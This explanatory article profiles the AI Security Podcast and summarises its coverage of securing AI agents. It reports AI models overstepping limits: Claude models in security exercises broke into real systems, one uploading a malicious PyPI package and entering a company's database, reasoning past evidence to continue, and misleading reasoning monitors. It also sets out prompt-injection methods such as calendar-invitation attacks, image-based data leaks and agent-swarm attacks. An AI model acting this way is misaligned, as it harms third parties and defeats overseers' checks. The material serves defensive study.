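# AI Security Podcast: Ashish Rajan and Caleb Sima's show on securing AI systems

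## The show, its hosts and its audience

*AI Security Podcast* is an interview and discussion show about protecting AI systems from attack and using AI to defend other systems. Ashish Rajan and Caleb Sima launched it in October 2023 and still host it. Both are former chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for an organisation's security, who decide what to buy, which risks to accept and what to do after a break-in. The show's page on Spotify for Creators, *AI Security Podcast*, lists CISOs first among its intended listeners, ahead of security architects and engineers.

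The hosts assume their listeners know some basic terms. A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces text or code in response to a prompt; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions such as sending email or changing files. The software around the model carries out each action the model selects and returns the result, which the model uses to select the next step. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. It matters for security because a wrong action, such as deleting a company's database, can do more harm than a wrong answer that misleads one reader.

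On the defensive side, many episodes return to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but someone still has to check them, so people who run these teams want to know how much of the work a model could do.

### Launch, new name and new publisher

The show began as the AI CyberSecurity Podcast. In the three-minute *AI CyberSecurity Podcast Launch Trailer* (9 October 2023), Rajan and Sima promised to cover AI and security "without FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). They also promised an episode every two weeks, in audio and video, each with a theme and a news segment called "What's Hot in AI". The trailer's notes pointed listeners to a sister show, the Cloud Security Podcast.

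The first three full episodes were a primer, and their notes survive in an old copy of the feed on Castbox, titled *AI CyberSecurity Podcast*. Part one covered the basic terms and the different kinds of machine learning, part two how language models work and what they cost to run, and part three how a company might deploy one and what could go wrong. They are a good starting point for newcomers, although the Spotify page, which has 50 episodes from February 2024 to June 2026, does not go back that far. The news segment appears in the chapter lists of the first four full episodes and then drops out.

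Old listings indicate that the hosts renamed the show between November 2024 and June 2025. The Castbox copy, whose newest episode dates from 4 November 2024, still has the original title. The statistics site My Podcast Data uses the present title in its entry for Kaizenteq's *AI Security Podcast*, which lists 29 episodes and chart positions up to 7 June 2025. Some sites kept the old name for longer, including the analytics service Pod Engine, which was still using it in October 2026.

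In February 2026, Apple's listing for the *AI Security Podcast* credited the "Kaizenteq Team" as publisher. By late May, it credited TechRiot.io, a company that also has an advisory business.

### Format and pace

Of the 50 episodes on the Spotify page, 20 feature only the two hosts, usually talking through a report, a product announcement or a conference they just attended. The other 30 have guests, mostly one at a time. At least five episodes come from events, including the RSA Conference (the security industry's big annual trade show in San Francisco), the smaller BSidesSF in the same city, and the Munich Cybersecurity Conference. One episode, from July 2025, is a repeat from the Cloud Security Podcast.

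The 50 episodes average about 53 minutes, ranging from 28 minutes for an October 2024 interview to 85 minutes for a four-way conversation in September 2025. Each episode's notes list timed chapters under the heading "Questions asked", and many also link to the tools and papers discussed. Several of the 2026 interviews close with questions about hobbies and favourite food. Pod Engine has transcripts of 57 episodes under the title *AI CyberSecurity Podcast*, but the full text requires a paid plan.

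Pod Engine lists 63 episodes, including the trailer, between 9 October 2023 and 7 October 2026, or one every 17 to 18 days. The trailer announced a fortnightly schedule, which would have produced 79 episodes in that time if strictly followed. Other descriptions of the show's frequency vary. Its YouTube channel advertises weekly episodes, My Podcast Data calculated one every 21 days, and Pod Engine itself labels the show "daily".

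Episodes came out less often than that average at first. The Castbox and Spotify lists together show three items in 2023 (one of them the trailer), about 16 in 2024 and 22 in 2025. Rajan and Sima had matched the 2025 total by 7 October 2026, releasing an episode about every 13 days. The show now runs slightly ahead of the schedule it missed for its first two years. Releases are still uneven. Five episodes came out in April 2026, while an earlier gap lasted nearly seven weeks, from late November 2024 to early January 2025.

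The latest available count is 63 episodes. Extrapolating from the hosts' 2026 pace, the total would have reached 67 or 68 by early December 2026. The three most recent episodes in Pod Engine's list cover the Black Hat security conference (15 September), the use of agents at the payments company Visa (2 October) and a way of feeding security information to agents (7 October). The show is young compared with Graham Cluley's general security podcast, which released *Smashing Security podcast #491* (2026) on 5 November.

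### The hosts

Rajan came to AI from cloud security, the protection of systems that companies run on computers rented from providers such as Amazon. He was head of security at PageUp, which makes recruitment and personnel software, and he teaches for the SANS Institute, a large security training organisation. In 2019 he founded the Cloud Security Podcast, which he had hosted for about four years when this show began. He appears more regularly than Sima, and in the first half of 2026 he recorded three episodes without him: an interview with a Google researcher, one at the Munich conference and a live session in San Francisco. He also appears on other people's shows. When N2K CyberWire, a network of security podcasts, announced a new show from the security company TrendAI in 2026, it listed Rajan as the guest for 7 May and described him as a CISO, author and host of both podcasts.

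Sima has spent most of his career starting security companies or running security for large companies. He founded SPI Dynamics, which sold tools for finding weaknesses in websites, and later Bluebox, which worked on the security of mobile apps. He then held security posts at the bank Capital One, the data company Databricks and the share-trading app Robinhood. He chairs the AI initiative of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes guidance, and runs a venture firm, WhiteRabbit. The MLSecOps Podcast, a show about securing machine learning, introduced him as having more than 25 years in the field. He is also the host who builds things on air. According to the notes for a February 2026 episode, he built a personal assistant from several cooperating agents over one holiday weekend without writing any of the code himself.

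The hosts' backgrounds suit the intended audience. Sima has both sold security products and been the person vendors pitch them to, and Rajan watched companies move to the cloud before they moved to AI. Neither made his name as a machine-learning researcher, so the show focuses more on what a company should do about a model than on how the model works.

### How many people listen

Nobody outside the show can say with any confidence how large its audience is. The hosts give no download figures on its Spotify or Apple pages or in its YouTube channel description. Rephonic, a podcast database, sells listener numbers to subscribers. The remaining public measures are ratings, chart positions and YouTube views, which give rather different impressions of the audience's size.

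The show has few ratings, but they are very good. Pod Engine lists nine on Apple in the United States, averaging 4.9 out of 5, and 40 on Spotify, averaging 4.8. The number of ratings seems to be growing slowly. Rephonic's entry for Kaizenteq's *AI Security Podcast* listed 48 when the show had 43 episodes, in late January or early February 2026, and Pod Engine's total was 49 twenty episodes later. This comparison is rough because the two services may draw on different stores and some of Pod Engine's numbers may be stale. Most listeners never rate anything, and no one knows what share of this audience does, so the high averages mostly show that the people who rated the show like it. One reviewer quoted by Rephonic leads research teams working on security and AI, and is the kind of listener Rajan and Sima want.

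Charts rank a show against its rivals in one country on one day. Rephonic lists six places in Apple's technology charts, the highest being 118th in India and the lowest 246th in the United States. My Podcast Data gives dated ones from spring 2025:

| Chart (Apple, technology) | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| France | 6 April 2025 | 95 |
| Germany | 21 April 2025 | 100 |
| Canada | 7 May 2025 | 81 |
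| Canada | 5 June 2025 | 96 |
| Canada | 6 June 2025 | 100 |
| Canada | 7 June 2025 | 80 |

The podcast reached its French chart position the day after a new episode, its German position three days after another, and its best Canadian position the day after a third. Its overnight jump of 20 places in Canada in June suggests that fairly small numbers of people separate the shows at this level. The positions are good evidence that the podcast has listeners in several countries, but they don't show how many, because Apple does not publish the number of listeners behind each position.

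The show's only large audience figure is its YouTube view count, which Pod Engine put at 1,387,403 on 15 September 2025. The show had released 35 items by then, including the trailer, so the average would be almost 40,000 views per item, which is hard to reconcile with a few dozen ratings.

One possible explanation is that the total includes the older Cloud Security Podcast. The two shows have separate channels, and the AI Security Podcast channel's description links to the other. However, Pod Engine does not name the channel it counted, so it may have confused the two.

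Short clips seem a more likely explanation. WhichPodcast's *AI Security Podcast* entry for the same channel gives a typical episode length of about one minute. Full episodes run for most of an hour, so that figure makes sense only if the channel consists largely of brief excerpts. Clips can collect many views from people who never watch a full interview. The channel had little other activity. In December 2025, a mirror of its message page showed eight posts with three likes and one reply in total, although several were quizzes or polls and the mirror may not have shown votes.

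The evidence fits a specialist show with a modest, international following and a much larger number of people who have seen only a minute or so of it. It doesn't show how many regular listeners are CISOs, which is what a sponsor would most want to know. A few hundred CISOs would be a commercially valuable audience but would barely affect any of these figures.

The podcast's audience figures can be confused with those of *The AI Security Podcast*, a separate programme by the AI security specialist Harriet Farlow whose title differs only by the article. Farlow's show began in 2024 and has 54 episodes. Pod Engine's entry for it recorded 14,890 YouTube views on the same day that the service credited Rajan and Sima with 1.39 million. Rephonic lists Farlow's programme second among podcasts that share an audience with theirs, directly below the Cloud Security Podcast. Rajan also appeared in May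 2026 on a TrendAI show with a similar title, *AI Security Brief*.

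## Prompt injection, red teaming and limits on agents

In a prompt injection attack, a language model treats text it reads as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material the model fetches, such as a web page or a calendar invitation, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's account. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break the rules its developer trained into it.

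People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and Rajan and Sima spent about nine minutes of a November 2024 episode on the difference. Their guests were Daniel Miessler of Unsupervised Learning and Joseph Thacker, who looks for flaws in AI applications and was then an engineer at AppOmni. The AI Security Podcast's episode notes list the chapter but don't give the answer. Thacker (2025) gave his own three months later, in a guide to hacking AI applications. He treats a jailbreak as a flaw in the model, and so mainly a problem for the company that trained it. He defines prompt injection as occurring whenever untrusted data enters an AI system. That makes it a problem for the application's developer too, who decides what the model reads and which tools it can use. Companies that pay outsiders for reporting flaws seldom accept jailbreaks, because most of them built their product on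 someone else's model.

Researchers tend to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by who the attacker is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) defines the attacker as the user in a jailbreak and a third party in an injection. Thacker defines injection more broadly. He includes the case of a customer who talks a carmaker's chatbot into selling a truck for a dollar, although no third party is involved.

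### Why guests call injection unsolved

Miessler returned in September 2025 with Jason Haddix of Arcanum Information Security, and the notes to that episode describe injection as a "fundamental, unsolved problem". Injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page as one stream of text. A database, by contrast, can take a command and its data separately, so a hostile entry in a web form stays data. Developers put tags around each part of the model's input and train the model to give web pages no authority, but this training does not guarantee that it will follow the tags.

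Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags matter. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of a tag. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being its reasoning under the correct tags, and 83% with no tags. The figure was still 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as coming from the user, which showed that style had overridden the tag.

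They also tested an agent by hiding a command to upload a file of secrets in a web page it had to summarise. An ordinary injection worked in 0–2% of runs on all but one of the models. Adding text that imitated the model's reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. Rewriting such forgeries in another style, with the argument unchanged, cut their average success rate from 61% to 10%. The models date from 2025, so the rates are probably out of date. The explanation is more durable, and it accounts for why models trained to recognise known attacks remain vulnerable to new ones.

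### The calendar invitation and Bursztein's remedies

Elie Bursztein, a Google research scientist who co-wrote the company's Secure AI Framework, described a real case in April 2026. According to the AI Security Podcast's notes, someone sent a malicious Google Calendar invitation, and an AI agent then executed unauthorised commands.

In such an attack, the attacker generally writes instructions into an invitation and sends it, and the calendar stores it like any other. When the victim later asks an assistant what is on today, the assistant fetches the day's entries, which puts the attacker's text in the model's input alongside the victim's question. If the model follows the instructions, the assistant carries them out. The episode calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim has clicked nothing. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nassi and colleagues in which an emailed invitation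 let attackers locate someone, steal data and turn on a boiler. Those results match the two main risks that *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) identifies: rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data.

Bursztein assumes that some injections will succeed and proposes ways to limit the damage. One is a mandate for each task, a checkable record of what the user asked for. The notes compare the agent to a contractor hired to paint the kitchen, who may have keys to the whole house but has no authority to sell the furniture. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about credentials, which can let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there. Ordinary requests are hard to turn into mandates. A mandate broad enough to cover "Sort out my travel" also leaves an attacker some room to misuse the agent.

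He also wants control over the order in which tools run. In the notes' example, an agent should never read private banking data and then browse the open internet, because a request to a website can leak the data. The opposite order is also dangerous because a web page can contain instructions about what to do next with the bank account. Thacker suggests stopping an agent from chaining further actions once its browsing tool has run. Ordinary software can enforce rules like these without judging whether text is malicious. But these rules also prevent some useful work, such as comparing flights online and then paying for one.

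The third remedy, a "semantic firewall", compares the meaning of a proposed action with the user's request before the action runs. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes a version already in commercial use, designed by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, that checks an agent's tool calls against the user's intent and plain-language rules. Because the check also has to interpret language, an attacker can try to fool it as well as the agent.

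Recent experiments mostly favour this approach over asking the model to protect itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, tested twelve published defences, most of which had reportedly stopped almost every attack. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers beat most of them more than 90% of the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with over 20,000 attacks, and every defence that depended on the model eventually failed. A filter in the application's code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. However, it only had to spot a planted secret in a reply, which is easier than recognising an email that the user never wanted to send.

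*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences in conditions closer to those of a working agent and found that some, especially those built into the surrounding system, still protected against an adapting attacker. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but the adapting attacker got past all of these except Progent, which controls the agent's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why that kind of defence might last, calling injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". It also warns that researchers have mostly tested the newer defences on fixed lists of attacks, the same method that made the older ones look so good.

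### Testing an application by attacking it

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. In ordinary security testing, a tester demonstrates a flaw, the developer fixes it, and a second test confirms the fix. This process suits language model applications poorly, because the same prompt may work on one run and fail on the next, so a single failed attack is little evidence that the application is secure. Developers also can't fully fix prompt injection and can only make it rarer or less harmful.

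Thacker's solo episode, in April 2025, was about the parts that developers can fix. The AI Security Podcast notes name three weaknesses that most companies miss:

- a chat window loads images automatically, so that a web address can carry private data to an outside server;
- an application runs code contained in the model's reply in a user's browser;
- a chatbot lets another website start a conversation in a user's name.

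Thacker distinguishes prompt injection as a vulnerability in itself from prompt injection as a new way to exploit flaws that web developers have known about for years. If a developer stops the chat window from loading outside images, even a successful injection can't leak data through them.

His guide rates applications on two scales: how likely untrusted text is to reach the model, and how much harm it could do there. A plain chatbot scores low on both, since the worst result is a misled user. An AI tool that reads server logs and opens tickets for staff rarely receives hostile text, but when it does, an outsider can create work inside the company. A SOC has a similar problem, because attackers can include text in their traffic instructing an AI analyst to ignore the alert.

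In May 2025, Leonard Tang, co-founder of the AI testing company Haize Labs, extended the discussion to systems that take in sound and images. The notes to his episode include the example of a voice system that picks up an injection from background noise. They also cover how precisely an attacker can control a model's output, which matters because an exploit may need an exact command and not just bad behaviour. Tang's list of future skills for red teamers includes discrete optimisation, here a systematic search for wording that produces a chosen result. For defence, he recommended precise classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. These are worth having, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites strong evidence that an attacker who keeps adjusting the attack gets past such detectors.

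By September 2025, Haddix and Miessler were focusing on the scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model (its tools, permissions, memory and checks). The notes describe attackers going through the model to reach a company's developers and connected applications. A tester who only talks to the chatbot would miss most of that. The episode also discussed how privacy rules in some regions prevent companies from logging prompts, so investigators may have no record of the text that caused the damage.

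Public competitions have since moved the same way. Since late 2025, the testing company Gray Swan has run indirect injection contests in which people try, for example, to get an agent to leak private data or make an unintended payment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a newer three-week contest with large prizes, in which people attack agents together with their production scaffolding.

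### Whose permissions an agent uses

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a standard for connecting models to tools and data. A company can put an MCP server in front of its ticketing system so that agents with an MCP client can read and change tickets. In an April 2025 episode, the hosts described MCP as a way to give AI "hands and feet". Their notes list remote command execution, weak authentication and excessive privileges among the risks, and include a prediction that a market for MCP firewalls will emerge. Sima has a stake in an MCP security company. That episode is the better source of a definition for newcomers, because the show's later notes expand the acronym incorrectly, as "Multi-Cloud Platform" in May and "Meta-Controller Protocol" in July.

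Every new connection makes an agent a more useful target for "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The calendar assistant is an example, since it could open the victim's files and the person who sent the invitation could not. The hosts included the confused deputy problem in their January 2026 forecasts.

In a June 2026 episode sponsored by Oso, the company's chief executive, Graham Neray, compared two ways of giving an agent authority. The agent can use the permissions of the person using it, or it can have its own account.

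Letting an agent borrow an employee's account is simple, but most employees have more access than their work requires. They rarely abuse it because they have judgement and limited time. According to the notes, an agent lacks that judgement and works at machine speed, so it could find the passwords to a live system and do serious damage before an analyst noticed. With a separate account, the company can restrict the agent, track its actions and shut it off without locking out an employee, but someone has to decide what the account may do. If a whole department shares the agent, its account needs access to everything the department uses, and a junior employee might get it to fetch a document he isn't allowed to open. Either arrangement can therefore produce a confused deputy.

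Neray also argued against banning "destructive" actions outright, because agents have to delete things to do their jobs, and a command that is harmless in a temporary folder can be disastrous on a company's main database. He wants rules that apply to particular data and change with the task, along with human approval. In April 2026, Igor Andriushchenko, head of security at the app-building company Lovable, preferred firmer limits, with a list of what agents may not do and no access to passwords for live systems. The two approaches can work together. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes separate identities for agents, rules that allow or deny them access, and a preview feature that permanently blocks access to chosen resources, whatever other permissions an agent inherits.

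### Is injection the main danger?

In January 2026 the hosts named prompt injection as the number one unsolved threat. Sounil Yu, co-founder of the security company Knostic, took a different view on the show in May. According to the episode notes, injection is a "red herring" compared with emergent behaviour, meaning harmful actions that no attacker prompted, such as an agent deleting a hard drive to complete a badly defined task.

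The same notes criticise OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can operate by text message, for violating Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). The rule concerns three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session unless a person supervises it. An email assistant with all three could read a hostile message, collect the user's private mail and send it to the attacker. Removing any one property prevents this attack. For instance, the assistant might read mail only from trusted senders, or wait for a person to approve each message it sends. In the notes, OpenClaw is criticized for taking untrustworthy input while having full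 power to change a system. The rule permits those two properties together, so OpenClaw violates it only if it can also access private data, which an agent on somebody's own computer usually can.

The rule is odd support for Yu's ranking, because Meta wrote it to contain prompt injection. Meta's warning that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges supports him more. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that reads only trusted material but can change live systems, which satisfies the rule but could still wipe a database by accident.

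Whether injection is a red herring also depends on how well current models resist it. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found only a weak link between a model's capability and its robustness in a large Gray Swan competition. Resistance has improved, though. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn, attacks taken from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

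Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker: sixteen AI agents in eight teams that shared notes and copied each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents had up to 320 tries to make a model perform a harmless but unrelated action. With Gemini 4 Argon running the attack, the models resisted in these shares of scenarios:

| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 tries | Resisted all tries |
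|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The researchers turned off the Gemini models' external defences, and a model might perform a harmless action but refuse a harmful one. In a smaller test with the defences on, a weaker attacker with 25 tries succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The trend still supports the hosts' view. When weaker models ran the attack and could not see its reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 tries in at least 96% of scenarios. That fell to 87% against an equally capable attacker.

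The best evidence for Yu's view came four months after his episode, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) by Anthropic. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems without any prompt injection. The models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Their prompts ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

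In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its environment was real, but in most reruns it continued.

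Anthropic had first reported three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and at that point considered them closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that interpretation and described two faults in the models: recklessness and biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the task continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

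This is serious support for Yu's claim that agents can do harm unprompted, but it doesn't show that injection is a distraction. Anthropic had told these models to attack something and had run them without their usual safeguards, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. An injection also lets an attacker choose the harm and repeat it against many victims. The hosts' ranking makes more sense for an agent that reads strangers' email, and Yu's for one that handles only trusted material but has wide powers. Neither the injection tests nor Anthropic's review measures losses in ordinary companies, so nobody can yet rank the two risks by the damage they do. The risks can also overlap. Simon Willison, a developer who has long written about injection, highlighted an OpenAI report of models in training that wrote injections into their own summaries, with no outside attacker.

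The incidents are also relevant to Bursztein's remedies, because a check on an agent's actions can work whether or not an attacker caused them. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. Monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims that everything was simulated misled them too. Anthropic believes that a simpler limit, cutting the test environments off from the internet as intended, would have prevented all of the incidents.

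## AI as a tool for defenders, and how the hosts' forecasts fared

Much of the show's advice on defence is about handling alerts in the security operations centre (SOC). Companies have for years automated part of this work with fixed scripts, which handle familiar types of alert but fail on anything unforeseen. In March 2024 Rajan and Sima asked Edward Wu, founder of Dropzone AI, which sells AI for this work, why automation had not got further. A language model could automate more of the work because it can read the result of one check and choose the next.

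### How a model handles an alert

A network ping is a short message that one computer sends to see whether another answers. It is usually harmless but can be part of an attack, and Box's *Big Security Bet #1*, a post by the file-storage company, uses it as an example. An agent would handle an alert about a ping roughly like this:

1. It gathers context, such as which machine sent the ping, what the machine is for and whether it has done this before.
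2. It investigates further, for instance by checking what the machine's user was doing and whether related signals appeared elsewhere.
3. It judges whether the ping is harmless, suspicious or impossible to classify on the evidence.
4. It recommends closing the alert or escalates it to an analyst, with a summary of what it found.

A mistake in the first step can make the later steps wrong too. A model's public training text won't include the fact that a company's backup server pings every machine at midnight, so someone has to tell the model. The *AI Security Podcast* notes on Wu's episode stress this kind of "reference data", along with precise prompts.

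Wu returned in April 2026 for a panel with Lou Manousos of Ent AI. The notes describe consistency as the ultimate test of an agent and warn of an "80% accuracy trap". Suppose a tool is right about 800 of 1,000 alerts. If all 200 errors concern one type of alert, people can review that type and trust the tool with the rest. If the errors are scattered, and the same alert might get a different verdict tomorrow, analysts have to recheck all 1,000. But consistency isn't enough, because if only ten of the alerts are real attacks, a tool that calls everything harmless is consistent and 99% accurate but misses all ten.

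### What Box's 38% measures

Heather Ceylan, Box's CISO, appeared a week after that panel. According to the episode notes, her team automated 38% of triage for "Tier 1" alerts, which first-level analysts handle. Box makes a narrower claim, that its agent runs predefined runbooks (written procedures for familiar situations) on about 38% of incoming events. These events are routine and lower-risk, and a person still reviews the agent's conclusions.

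The figure therefore measures how much of the queue the agent works on, not how much time the company saves or how often the agent is right. Box publishes neither the share of harmless events that the agent escalates nor the share of real attacks that it recommends closing. The second number matters more, but it is harder to get because analysts seldom reopen closed alerts. A team could estimate it by reinvestigating a random sample of closed alerts and by staging attacks. It would also help to know how many of these events an ordinary script could have handled, since scripts are best at routine cases.

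In ITPro's later interview, *Agents on the frontline*, Ceylan said Box was only starting to measure the return on its security agents. People still decided which alerts became incidents.

Box says more about what went wrong. When an email lacked some of the results that show whether its sender is genuine, the model sometimes made them up. If a form required a list of findings, the model might fill it in without having found anything. It also labelled harmless internet addresses as suspicious, which gave analysts more work. Box responded by making the prompt resemble a written policy. The model now has to check things in a fixed order, cite evidence before reaching a conclusion and stop at the first suspicious sign. This should make the agent more consistent, but it loses some of the flexibility that made a model attractive.

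Jackie Bow, who works on threat detection at Anthropic, was less worried about models making things up in the episode that Rajan and Sima repeated in July 2025. According to the notes, she saw a use for letting a model "hallucinate" within limits, to suggest lines of investigation that a person might miss. The two approaches are compatible if the model's guesses only determine where to look next, because a bad lead then wastes a search, while a made-up finding can lead analysts to close a real case.

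### Writing the rules that raise alerts

Most alerts come from detection rules, which are searches that run over a company's logs and trigger when something matches. Dylan Williams, who had spent nearly ten years in security operations and detection, discussed these rules in February 2025. The episode's chapter list includes how AI is changing the way they are written and the bolder idea of using the model itself as the detector.

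A detection rule takes little compute, gives the same answer every time and lets an analyst see why it fired. A model reading the logs directly might detect an attack that no rule describes, but it uses more compute per event and its answers can vary. For most companies it makes sense to have a model draft the rules and ordinary software run them.

Box's *Big Security Bet #2* describes such a system. Agents read published reports about attackers, pick out the methods that matter to Box and compare them with its existing rules. They draft rules to fill the gaps and test them on old logs to count the false alarms they would have caused. An analyst reviews the result. Box expects this to turn days of work into minutes, but it gives no measurements and says the project is at an early stage.

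The model can turn a report about one narrow behaviour into a rule that matches far too much, or rely on a field that is often wrong in Box's logs. The company also warns that writing rules faster without testing them as rigorously would only produce bad rules sooner. Testing a rule on old logs shows how often it fires on normal activity, but the logs may contain no example of the new attack, in which case they can't show whether the rule would catch it.

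### Buttercup and the case for engineering

In November 2025 the hosts interviewed Michael Brown of the security firm Trail of Bits. He was the lead designer of Buttercup, which came second in the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls the challenge the largest contest so far for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help.

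Trail of Bits (2025) explained the scoring while the final was under way. A system could prove that a flaw existed by producing an input that crashed the program or set off an error detector. It earned more points for a patch that removed the cause without breaking the program's normal functions. Teams could also score by sorting real warnings from false ones.

Brown described Buttercup's method on another podcast, OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). He said models were poor at finding a crashing input just by reading code, while fuzzers, which run a program on altered inputs until something breaks, were good at it but slow. Buttercup therefore has a model write promising inputs for the fuzzer to start from. A crash both reveals the flaw and proves it exists. Several AI agents with separate engineering, security and quality-checking roles then write a patch, and conventional tools help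 check their work.

The results support his account of Buttercup's success, and DARPA confirms that it placed second. According to Trail of Bits (2025), Buttercup found 28 flaws and patched 19 in a final with 48 challenges across 23 open-source projects. CyberScoop reported that the seven finalists together found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, taking 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and patched 11 of the 12 in Java code but none of the six in C.

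Brown acknowledged that the models had probably seen the open-source code in training, which makes patching easier. A company's private code would be a harder test.

The show's notes summarise his main lesson as AI being the commodity and engineering the thing that set teams apart. A slide deck, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, lends this some support, because the teams relied on many of the same models. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was among the three most used at Trail of Bits, third-placed Theori and Shellphish. The spending figures complicate the picture:

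| Team | Spent on models | Spent on other computing | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (1st) | $29,400 | $73,900 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits (2nd) | $21,100 | $18,500 | $181 |
| Theori (3rd) | $11,500 | $20,300 | $151 |
| fuzzing_brain | $12,200 | $63,200 | $490 |
| Shellphish | $2,900 | $54,900 | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1,100 | $38,700 | $379 |
| LACROSSE | $631 | $7,100 | $751 |

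The two leading teams spent the most on models, so heavy use of AI may have helped them. However, dividing total spending by cost per point gives Trail of Bits about 219 points and Theori about 211, although Theori spent little more than half as much on models as Trail of Bits. Good engineering could explain that, but when every team can use the same models, engineering is most of what differs between them. The contest couldn't test how a well-built system with an old model would do against a simple one with a much better model.

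Brown acknowledged in February 2026 that newer models do some of the work his team had built by hand, such as breaking a large problem into smaller ones. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tested how much a harness, another word for scaffolding, still helps. A general harness, built around a carefully written prompt, helped all four models find more security flaws than minimal instructions did. Adding information about the particular code helped only Gemma, while GPT-5.5, GLM and Composer found fewer flaws than with the general harness alone.

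So a weaker form of Brown's lesson still holds. Scaffolding helps, but a team has to retest it with each new model and be ready to discard parts of it. Verification is probably the part to keep, though crashes can't confirm every flaw. Brown told Cybersecurity Dive that AI was extending automated tools to "logic bugs", which conventional tools miss. For example, a shop's software may let customers apply the same voucher twice and never crash.

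### Mythos, fast patching and decoys

The hosts devoted an episode in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and write working attacks on them. Anthropic was sharing the model with selected companies through Project Glasswing, which, according to the notes, gave them 100 days to patch before a public release.

The hosts concluded that the usual 30-day patching cycle was obsolete. The notes advise companies to patch within hours, assume that an intruder is already inside and set up decoys, or honeypots, such as fake servers or passwords that no employee has reason to use. Anyone who uses one is probably an intruder, so decoys produce few false alarms. They also work when the intruder got in through an unknown flaw.

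The urgency comes partly from the Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it becomes public. The show's notes gave this time as under two days in March and under six hours in April. The downward trend is more believable than either figure. An eightfold fall in a month seems unlikely, so the two episodes may have used different measures.

Visa is a useful test of the advice, and it was the subject of an episode on 2 October. Pod Engine's page for the *AI CyberSecurity Podcast* lists Subra Kumaraswamy, Visa's CISO, among recent guests. He had already co-written an account of the company's part in Glasswing, *Visa Releases Its AI-Powered Cyber Defense System to Open Source* (Taneja and Kumaraswamy, 2026), which reports that Mythos found new flaws at Visa, some of them rated critical. Visa's existing controls, such as barriers between parts of its network, would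 have stopped an outsider from exploiting the critical ones.

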